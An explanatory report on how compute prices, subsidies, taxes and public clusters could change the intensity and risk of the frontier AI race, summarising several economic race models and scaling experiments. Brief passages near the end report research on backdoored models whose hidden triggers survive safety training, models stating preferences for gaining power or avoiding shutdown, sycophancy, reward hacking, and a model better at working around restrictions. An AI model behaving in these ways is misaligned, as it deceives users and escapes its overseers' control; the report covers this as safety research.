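# Compute Pricing and Public Compute as a Government Lever on the AI Race

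## How the price of computing power affects an AI race

Compute, or computing power, means the chips, data centres and electricity used to build and run artificial intelligence. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips called GPUs, and they need more chips afterwards to answer users' requests. Training a recent leading model takes about 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and companies use many times as much compute on experiments and models they never release.

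Compute is expensive and currently scarce. Some governments have begun to run computing centres for their own researchers and companies, pay part of the rental bill or offer cheap electricity. People who think AI is advancing too fast have instead proposed taxes or limits that would make compute more expensive. All of these policies may change the intensity of the race among frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), meaning how much effort they put into advancing quickly. The policies may also change the risk of disaster, which depends on safety effort as well as on speed.

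### What an hour of compute costs

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that a typical American AI data centre whose servers can draw one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), costs $8.5 billion a year. The owner buys the servers, networking equipment, building and substations up front, so Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its working life, including wear and the cost of finance. Each year's cost includes 24% of the purchase price of servers and networking equipment, and 13% of the price of buildings. A $4 million rack of servers therefore adds nearly $1 million a year. The remaining costs are electricity, maintenance, staff, water, land and taxes.

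Electricity makes up about 7% of the total cost, based on Epoch AI's inputs. A facility of this size that runs at 71% of capacity, with 14% extra power for cooling and other overheads, uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million at 8.34 cents each.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites about $1,000 a year to power one H100, an older Nvidia chip still used as a yardstick for compute, against more than $15,000 a year to rent it. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects power to make up a larger share for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin hardware. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the company forecasts a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion per gigawatt and hardware depreciation of about six times that. Power would then be about a seventh of the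 two combined, and a smaller share once financing and upkeep are included.

The working life of the servers matters far more than electricity. If the servers last three years instead of seven, Epoch AI's total rises from about $7 billion a year to about $13 billion, an increase of about ten times the electricity bill.

A government that halved the price of power for a data centre would cut the cost of its compute by three or four per cent. Epoch AI notes in its piece on the war that an owner who has already paid for the chips will keep them running through almost any rise in the power price. Planned sites are more sensitive, because some cloud companies work on thin margins and a rise of 10–20% in total cost could make a project unviable. In the United States, getting a grid connection is the harder constraint. Ostrovsky reports that shortages of grid connections have pushed AI companies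 to generate power on site, and argues that an operator who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the electricity. A developer may therefore gain more from a quick connection than from cheaper power.

### Price and quantity

A subsidy lowers what someone pays for compute, but it does not by itself create chips. Whether it adds compute or only moves it between users depends on how tight the market is, and in 2026 the market has been very tight. The rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Chips for rent without a long contract had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also brokers such rentals, so it has some stake in reporting a shortage. But later price lists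 also suggest a tight market. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's cloud business raised the price of an H100 hour on its prepaid plan from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026.

Suppose developers can rent 100 chips this year, nobody can supply more, and $2 an hour is the highest price at which they still rent all 100. If the state then pays $1 of the hourly price for every developer, they will bid $3, and the price will rise to $3 because there are still only 100 chips. The extra dollar goes to the owners of the chips, and nobody trains a model any faster. If the state pays the dollar only for universities, the universities outbid some other users and get those users' chips. The subsidy then works as rationing, which means deciding who gets scarce compute by rule or application instead of by price.

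In the longer run, higher rents make it worth building more chips and data centres, so some of the subsidy turns into new supply. How much depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the quantity sellers offer when the price changes by one per cent. For AI chips it is low in the short run, since a new factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build. Demand also seems to respond little to price. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what their users pay. If so, rents could rise a long way before customers stopped buying.

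Until late 2025, many cloud companies had idle chips and competed on price. In such a market, a subsidy increases the amount of compute in use. When all chips are already in use, the same subsidy only changes who uses them. A small country's subsidy can still increase compute at home, because it barely moves the world price and can draw in chips from abroad.

### The tools a state has

- A public cluster is a set of linked chips that the state buys or rents and shares out among users it chooses, so it settles quantity and price together.
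- A compute voucher is a government credit that pays part of the cost of renting chips from a cloud company, and it lowers the price only for those who hold one.
- Cheaper electricity for data centres lowers running costs, which are the smaller part of the bill.
- Cloud conditions are duties on the companies that rent out chips, for instance to check who their customers are or to refuse some of them.
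- A compute tax is a charge on chips, data centres, computing time or AI use.
- Rationing ranges from a committee that scores applications for time on a university machine to a legal limit on how many chips factories may make.

A government can attach terms to most of these. Under conditional access, it offers cheap compute, or any compute at all, only to users that accept stated obligations, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Whether a developer accepts depends on what it can get if it refuses (its outside option), which is usually compute at the market price.

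### The case for allocating compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for using these tools deliberately. Its nineteen co-authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Its argument starts from the fact that chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count the chips in them, and a handful of companies control key steps of the supply chain. A government can therefore influence which AI systems are built, when, and by whom. Sastry and colleagues call this influence "allocation".

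Governments could use public compute to favour some kinds of AI over others. They could give it to work on climate, health or education that the market undervalues, to safety research, or to defensive technology such as AI for cybersecurity, so that defences arrive before the threats. A safe system may cost more to build than an unsafe one, a difference known in the field as the safety tax. Sastry and colleagues suggest that subsidised compute may encourage developers to build safely, citing a 2023 model of compute prices and safety.

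Allocation can also change who takes part. Export controls keep chips from particular countries. Reserving some capacity at a low price could bring in poorer countries, much as national research clusters bring in universities.

The boldest way for a government to use compute is to set the pace of the whole AI field. Sastry and colleagues consider a quota on the number of AI chips that factories may make each year. They find it crude because it would raise prices, hurt those who already struggle to pay, discourage investment in factories, and give the government no say over who gets chips beyond pricing some buyers out. Their alternative is a compute reserve. A public body would buy most or all of the leading chips at market value, then sell or lease them at a pace it considered safe. It might, for example, fill half of each order immediately and the rest six months later. Because the reserve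 would pay full price, chipmakers would still have a reason to expand. But it would need a great deal of public money, its chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and it would give a few officials power over an entire technical field.

Sastry and colleagues raise several objections to allocation, and they disagree with one another about whether any of these measures is desirable. Many economists hold that cash helps recipients more than benefits in kind, because recipients know best what they need. This argument is weaker when computing power is sold out, because cash then only helps one buyer outbid another. It also doesn't address the aim of a government that wants to steer research, not simply help researchers. Subsidised chips are also of little use to a group without skilled staff. Non-profit and academic projects can be risky too. Poorly supervised public grants have paid for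 risky research in other sciences, so cheap compute also needs oversight.

When a government slows its own developers, it also leaves their rivals elsewhere free to carry on, a problem for which Sastry and colleagues cite older theoretical work on races.

### A model of a race

That theory is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. The team with the highest score wins.

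The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

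1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The gain is small when μ is large, because capability then decides most of the outcome.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a benefit of ε*se*/μ.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The cost is ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams settle at a safety level of one half and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams settle at one fifth and face 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

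More teams mean more risk because of step 3. A team's recklessness harms it only when it wins, and it rarely wins against many rivals, but cutting a corner still gives it as large an advantage as before.

As an exception, extra teams lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals' and μ is high enough. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and with many teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. This exception applies to races that are already fairly safe. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and a little over 1% with five.

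When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, divided by *e*, so a closer race is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss subsidies, but their formula implies that compute which helps the runner-up catch up would make the leader less careful. A subsidy that brings in new teams raises *n*, which has the effect already described. Merging teams lowers *n* and has the opposite effect, which is one argument for a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI". Sastry and colleagues include such a project among the uses of compute allocation.

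The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI models every few months and share a market. It also assumes that safety never helps a team win, although customers may prefer a reliable product. It leaves out compute, so any conclusion about the price of compute needs an extra assumption about how cheaper chips affect the number of teams or the gaps between them.

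### Why faster and riskier are different

The model also doesn't give the date on which the winner finishes. Its scores only rank the teams, so if all the teams cut their safety by the same amount, the same team wins, but a disaster is more likely.

Conversely, a general compute subsidy could speed up AI without changing how careful each developer is. Suppose a government gives every team the same amount of extra compute, and this adds the same amount to every team's capability. In practice, every team would then reach a given level of ability sooner. But the differences between their scores would stay the same, so the temptation to cut corners and the risk would not change either.

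Speed can also be dangerous in a way the model leaves out, because safety research and public institutions need calendar time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that slowing down could be justified because AI may improve faster than the means of controlling it. A policy on compute therefore needs to be assessed separately on how soon powerful systems arrive and on how much care their builders take. A subsidy might, for example, make powerful systems arrive sooner but also pay for a great deal of testing.

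### Private and public scale

How much a state can influence any of this depends on its share of the compute. The largest sites now belong to private companies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The United States government's most ambitious counterparts are Solstice and Equinox, two machines whose size the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gives in Nvidia Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 MW supports about 24,000 chips of that generation, a ratio that can be used to roughly convert the size of the public machines to megawatts.

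| Site | Who runs or uses it | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW | Running, November 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | Running, November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | Running, November 2026 |
| Solstice | US Department of Energy | 100,000 chips, roughly 210 MW | Announced without an opening date |
| Equinox | US Department of Energy | 10,000 chips, roughly 20 MW | Expected in 2026 |

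When Solstice opens, it will be about a fifth of the size New Carlisle has already reached, and private sites will have grown further by then. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. An earlier Epoch AI study of 500 systems, reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The leading private systems were growing 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

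Public machines can make a large difference to smaller users. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Ten thousand chips would transform such a researcher's work. Frontier developers buy computing power on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies signing four- or five-year contracts for 50 MW, 100 MW or more at a time, so the whole of Equinox would be smaller than one of those deals. At Epoch AI's figure, a government would need to spend more than $4 billion a year to cover half the cost of one gigawatt for such a company.

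## A 2023 model of compute prices and safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents the model of compute prices and safety that Sastry and colleagues cite. Developers in this model gain capability by paying for compute, rather than by luck as in the earlier race model, and they can use the same compute for safety instead. A government can therefore influence both how hard developers race and how careful they are by changing the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race safer under some conditions and more dangerous under others, and that subsidizing the developer who seems to deserve it most can backfire.

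### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price of *r* per unit and splits it between performance (*X*ₚ units) and safety (*X*ₛ units). All developers choose at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

Compute produces performance, *p*, according to this formula:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

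*B* stands for productivity, so a developer with twice the *B* gets twice the performance from the same chips. The exponent β is an elasticity, so one per cent more compute raises performance by about β per cent. At β = 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because neural network performance tends to follow such a curve in experiments.

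Safety, *s*, has a similar formula with one extra term:

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. At *s* = 9, the probability of no disaster, *s*/(1 + *s*), is 90%. *A* measures how productive safety work is, and α how quickly safety grows with the compute spent on it. The last term links safety to performance through θ. At θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of being safe unless the developer puts more compute into safety. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and below zero, better systems are also safer. A high θ means a large safety tax. Jensen and colleagues expect a low or negative θ where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

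A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of everyone's performance:

*q* = *p* / (sum of all developers' *p*)

Economists call a race of this kind a contest. If two developers have performance of 3 and 1, the first has a 75% chance of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing.

The probability that nobody causes a disaster is σ, and the model has two ways of calculating it:

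- If the risks are independent, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The safe probabilities are then multiplied together, so two developers who are each 90% safe give σ = 81%.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster, σ is the average of the developers' safe probabilities, weighted by their chances of winning. The same two developers give σ = 90%.

Each developer tries to make its expected payoff, *u*, as large as possible:

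*u* = σᵢ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The first part is the chance of winning the prize without a disaster, where σᵢ is the probability of a safe outcome if this developer wins. The second is the chance of a disaster times the developer's loss from it, *d*. The third is the developer's spending on compute. Two equal developers with *s* = 9, independent risks and *d* = 1 would each expect 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 1 = 0.215 before paying for compute. Developers in this model value safety only because they would lose the prize and the amount *d* in a disaster.

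### A higher price for everyone

Jensen and colleagues first look at identical developers who all pay the same price. Their Claim 1 is that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. This holds for both ways of adding up the risk.

1. Put the formula for performance into the formula for safety. This gives *s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) × *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ).
2. Multiply both kinds of compute by the same number *c*. The odds *s* then change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ).
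3. If α is larger than θβ, scaling everything up makes the developer safer. If α is smaller, the extra performance does more damage than the extra safety work can repair.
4. A higher price makes developers buy less of both kinds of compute. That raises safety only when scaling up would have lowered it, which means when θβ > α, or θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and each developer starts at *s* = 9, a 90% chance of causing no disaster. The price then halves and each developer doubles both kinds of compute. At θ = 1.5, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and each developer's chance of causing no disaster falls to 88.3%. At θ = 0.5, the factor is 2^(0.25), or 1.19, and the chance rises to 91.5%.

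The example keeps the split between performance and safety fixed, but developers would change it. For two identical developers with independent risks, setting the derivatives of the payoff to zero gives each one's spending in money:

- on safety: *rX*ₛ = ασ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)
- on performance: *rX*ₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)]

The price does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so at a given level of safety, developers spend the same amount of money whatever compute costs. Halving the price therefore doubles both amounts of compute, as in the example. Once safety has changed, developers shift their budgets slightly in the opposite direction, which partly offsets the change. Suppose developers lose only the prize in a disaster (*d* = 0). At θ = 1.5, each developer then raises safety's share of its budget from 22% to 24%, and its chance of causing no disaster falls to 89.1%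 instead of 88.3%. At θ = 0.5, the chance rises to 91.0% instead of 91.5%.

A higher price reduces performance in both cases, so it always lowers the intensity of this race. Whether it also lowers the risk depends on θ. A compute tax could therefore slow the race while making it more dangerous, and a general subsidy could do the reverse.

The introduction of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reverses the condition, stating that safety rises with the price when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. The abstract, derivation and conclusion are all consistent with θ > α/β.

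### One very large subsidy

A government could also make compute cheaper for some developers than for others, for instance by paying part of one company's cloud bill. Claim 2 is that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a safe outcome as likely as the government wants, if *d* is above zero.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate this by keeping one developer's price at 1 and lowering the other's. Unless θ is low, the race at first becomes more dangerous, but as the price approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100% at every θ they plot.

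A small subsidy does harm for much the same reason as a general price cut. The two developers are still close, so performance is still worth pursuing, and the favoured developer uses much of its extra compute to improve it. When θ is high, that makes its system more dangerous. Its rival, now slightly behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up.

With a very large subsidy, a developer gains little from extra performance. When two developers are level, a 10% improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. When one is already 20 times better than the other, the same improvement raises its chance only from 95.2% to 95.7%. That developer has almost nothing to gain by racing but could still lose the prize in a disaster, so it uses its cheap compute for safety.

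If two developers are equally productive and β = 0.5, one needs 400 times the other's compute to perform 20 times better. Frontier developers now operate sites of around a gigawatt, so no subsidy could give one of them 400 times the compute of the next unless the government also took compute away from the rest.

Claim 2 requires *d* to be above zero because, with independent risks, the losing rival can still cause a disaster. Each developer's spending on safety is proportional to *q* + *d*. A rival with almost no chance of winning has a *q* near zero, so it would spend almost nothing on safety if it also lost nothing in a disaster (*d* = 0).

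The result also depends on the prize being fixed in size. Jensen and colleagues note that it would not strictly hold if developers valued better performance for its own sake, for example because they wanted advanced AI sooner. Companies earn more from better models even when they lead the market, so a real leader would probably keep spending heavily on performance. The model also leaves out any harm from one company controlling the field, which many people would consider dangerous.

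### Help for the more productive developer

Most subsidies are too small to end a race. The remaining claims are about which developer to help with a moderate subsidy. In the plotted examples, the favoured developer pays half its competitor's price for compute.

In Claim 3, one developer gets more performance from each chip. If it is twice as productive (its *B* is twice as high) and both developers spend the same amount on performance, it has a 67% chance of winning. If its compute price then halves while its budget stays the same, and β = 0.5, its performance rises by 41% and its chance of winning rises to 74%. If the weaker developer gets the discount instead, the gap narrows and the stronger one's chance falls to 59%.

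If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1. That covers every case in which performance makes safety harder, and some in which it makes safety easier. A developer with a secure lead has room to be careful and is also the most likely to win.

If the risks are independent, which developer it is better to help depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to spend on safety, but a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is better to help the weaker one. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety. It is then better to help the stronger one, because this eases the pressure on it, while the weaker one would cut corners either way.

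A government can also choose to subsidise nobody. In the examples that Jensen and colleagues plotted, this was the safest choice when θ was very high, and helping the stronger developer was the safest of the subsidies. At moderately high values of θ, subsidising only the stronger developer was the safest choice overall. Where the safety tax is high, a programme that uses cheap compute to help smaller companies catch up raises the risk, much as a closer race does in the earlier model.

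### Help for the more safety-conscious developer

Whether it works for a government to help the developer who worries most about safety depends on what that developer is worried about.

In Claim 4, the developers disagree about *A*, the amount of safety a unit of compute provides. The developer with the lower estimate believes safety takes more compute, and Jensen and colleagues call it the safety-conscious one. In their example, the true value of *A* is 10, which the safety-conscious developer knows. If the other developer believes *A* is 20, it will put its chance of avoiding disaster at about 95% (odds of 18 to 1), when the chance is really 90% (9 to 1).

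When the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious developer is better than subsidising its rival. An overconfident developer would not use the subsidy to be more careful, because it thinks it has already done enough. When the disagreement is modest, helping the overconfident developer can be safer. If the risks are independent, the case for subsidising the safety-conscious developer fails even when the disagreement is large.

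A developer can also be safety-conscious because it expects a disaster to cost it more, which means that it has a higher *d*. Jensen and colleagues examine this in an appendix, and for many parameter values they find that it is better to subsidise the developer who worries less. Four steps lead to this result:

1. The less worried developer reacts more strongly to competition. When it falls behind, it moves compute from safety to performance.
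2. A subsidy for the worried developer puts the less worried one behind, so it cuts corners. The worried developer may not be able to make up for this with its own extra safety work.
3. A subsidy for the less worried developer gives it a lead. It has less need to race, and it can spend more on safety.
4. The worried developer is now behind, but it gives up less safety to catch up, because a disaster would cost it so much.

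The result does not always hold. In one plotted example, where one developer's *d* is twice the other's and the risks are independent, helping the less worried developer is better at every value of θ. When Jensen and colleagues make safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the worried developer becomes better once θ is high enough. In the first example, if only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the less worried developer is better only at moderately high θ.

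All the developers in these examples want to win the prize. Jensen and colleagues point out that someone who cared only about safety would behave differently, so these results do not count against giving compute to a safety laboratory outside the race.

### Weak points of the model

The equilibrium has no simple formula, so Jensen and colleagues found it by computer. Their program starts from a guess about what each developer spends, works out each one's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. They accepted a claim if it held for every set of parameter values they tested, and they say that the claims are not strict mathematical results. This matters little for Claim 1, because algebra supports it. But Claim 2 concerns what happens as a price approaches zero, and Claim 4 is meant to hold whatever the other parameters are, so a finite number of tests can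 make them plausible but cannot prove them. The analysis usually includes only two developers, and each knows everything about the other, including its beliefs.

In the model, the government also has full information. It knows how productive each developer is and what each believes, and it can set a separate price for each. In reality, a company that wants cheap compute has a strong incentive to exaggerate its concern about safety, and Jensen and colleagues leave the effects of such concealment to later work.

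In the 2023 model, developers cannot enter or leave the race. This is a serious gap in a model of prices, since cheap compute attracts new companies and expensive compute drives out weak ones. In the earlier race model, extra teams usually raise the risk. If the same is true here, a tax that removed competitors could make the race safer even when θ is below α/β, and a general subsidy could make it more dangerous by attracting new ones.

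In the model, anyone can buy as much compute as they like at the going price. In a sold-out market, a general subsidy hardly changes the price developers actually pay, so Claim 1 hardly applies. Compute is also the only input, so the model leaves out researchers and data. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that more compute without more data is an inefficient way to improve a model. If safety work is limited more by a shortage of skilled people than of chips, then its true α is small, the threshold α/β is low, and cheaper compute is more likely to do harm.

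Like the earlier model, the 2023 model does not include time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to a similar race among three laboratories that divide a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, because they come from a scenario in which laboratories race at full speed for 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories speed up, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. Requiring all three to raise the share of compute for safety from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, and they respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The 2023 model contains the same reaction, since developers in it spend more on performance when *s* is higher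 and θ is positive.

The government in the 2023 model also cannot make compute cheaper only for safety, because the same chips are used for both safety and performance. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), points out that outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, partly because good safety research can also advance capability. A developer could therefore accept cheap chips for safety and move its other chips to performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work study contracts that give a discount in return for a promised level of safety.

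### Does safety scale with compute as fast as capability?

The sign of the effect in Claim 1 depends on how α, β and θ compare in real systems. Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on this when they wrote. They cited Bai and others (2022), in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew.

According to the formula for safety, a developer that uses more compute for performance must increase its safety compute in proportion to *X*ₚ^(θβ/α) to keep *s* constant. The exponent θβ/α is greater than 1 exactly when θ > α/β. Claim 1 therefore depends on whether, as models get bigger, the compute needed to keep them equally safe grows faster than the compute needed to build them. Experiments can address this question, and more recent ones come closer to measuring this growth.

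Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated such exponents after publishing the analysis plans in advance. One study reused data from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They had trained language models with between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to classify text, attacked them with strings of characters designed to cause mistakes, and then trained them on the attacked examples. Canale calculated how much compute this last step needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on a spam filter to 10% or less. Across models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, this safety compute grew with model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of the compute used to build the model, safety compute fell from about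 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

In the other study, Canale gave the same corrective training to seven versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available Chinese models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One test measured false answers, and another measured "stated dispositions", such as choosing answers that favour gaining power or avoiding shutdown. A third measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

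The last column of the table applies these exponents to the 2023 model, assuming α = 0.5 and a developer that starts out 90% safe and doubles its compute while keeping the same split.

| Risk | Exponent | Verdict in Canale | Safety after doubling all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Cost grows more slowly than model size | 92.8% |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | Cost grows more slowly than model size | 91.5% |
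| Attacks on a spam filter | 0.60 | Cost grows more slowly than model size | 91.2% |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | Undetermined | 90.3% |

All four exponents are below 1. If they held for the most advanced systems, cheaper compute for everyone would make the race slightly safer, but these exponents could easily be too low.

One reason is model size. In the second study, the cost rose more steeply among the larger models, where the local exponent for false answers and for dispositions approached 1. Canale also proves that when the total cost is the sum of the costs of several risks growing at different rates, an estimate from small models will be too low for large ones. A single risk with an exponent above 1 will eventually outweigh many that are easy to handle. The spam-filter estimate is also biased because the smaller models went through more rounds of training. Canale makes no claim about frontier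 models.

Hidden dangers may also behave differently from visible ones. Canale planted a "backdoor" in models, meaning a bad response that appears only after a secret trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the trainer did not know it, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. No exponent describes this second case well, because the trainer lacks knowledge rather than compute.

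The 2023 model leaves out attackers, who also buy compute. Howe and colleagues found that for a model of a given size, attacks succeed more often when attacker and defender both double their compute. A price cut that reaches everyone would then help attackers more than defenders. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, very large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. But size alone does not protect a model. Without safety training, one group of larger spam filters was easier to fool than a model with a fiftieth of their parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with greater size helping more against some types of attack than others.

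Developers can also use compute to let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. This can improve performance and safety together, which corresponds to a low θ. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that when two OpenAI models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any special training against them, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in small open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could access its intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so a developer who skimped on safety training cannot easily make up for it later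 with more compute.

Some experiments measure the safety tax directly. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safe again but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning tests. The method that restored the most safety also lowered accuracy the most. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, and modelled the chance of successful supervision as depending on their gap in ability. If a developer's best system becomes more capable than the systems trusted to supervise it, then performance itself lowers safety, as when θ is positive. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, the model appeared to be the best aligned that the company had released, but its greater skill at software and cybersecurity also made it better at working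 around restrictions.

Research can reduce the tax without changing chip prices. Anthropic screens conversations with its models for dangerous requests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version of this screening that uses 3.5% of the extra compute its predecessor needed and refuses 0.05% of ordinary queries. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a way to train reasoning models for safety that is meant to leave their reasoning intact. In the 2023 model, such inventions raise *A*, the productivity of safety work. They make every developer safer at any price of compute, though developers offset part of the gain by racing harder.

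The exponents in the table describe the cost of applying a known remedy, so whether compute can speed up inventions of this kind is a separate question. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, nine AI agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting older methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

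Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then gave similar agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task). The agents' best method for each problem reduced it on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not refine theirs after seeing the results.

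Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of researchers currently limits progress on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Agents of this kind turn compute into research, so they should raise α, and with it the level of θ at which cheaper compute starts to do harm. Measuring the change would require giving teams of different sizes the same problem. But the agents can also do capability research, which would raise β. So far they suit only problems with a clear score, which excludes deception that no test detects.

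## A 2026 model of when extra resources make a race safer

The 2023 model keeps the number of developers fixed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms changes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make a disaster less likely when there are few firms, but more likely when there are many.

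### Speed against safety

Each firm in the model has limited resources, such as compute, and divides them between speed and safety. Using more on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while using more on safety lowers the risk of a disaster but delays AGI. A disaster harms every firm, whoever caused it. The relevant risk is the chance of a disaster once somebody has reached AGI.

A simplified race shows how this can work. Its formulas and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

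- Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. All firms choose at the same time and cannot change their minds later.
- A firm's chance of reaching AGI in any year is proportional to the amount it spends on speed.
- If the firm that gets there first has put a share *x* into speed, the chance of a disaster is also *x*.
- The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every firm 1.
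- Firms discount the future at 10% a year, so they prefer gains early and losses late.

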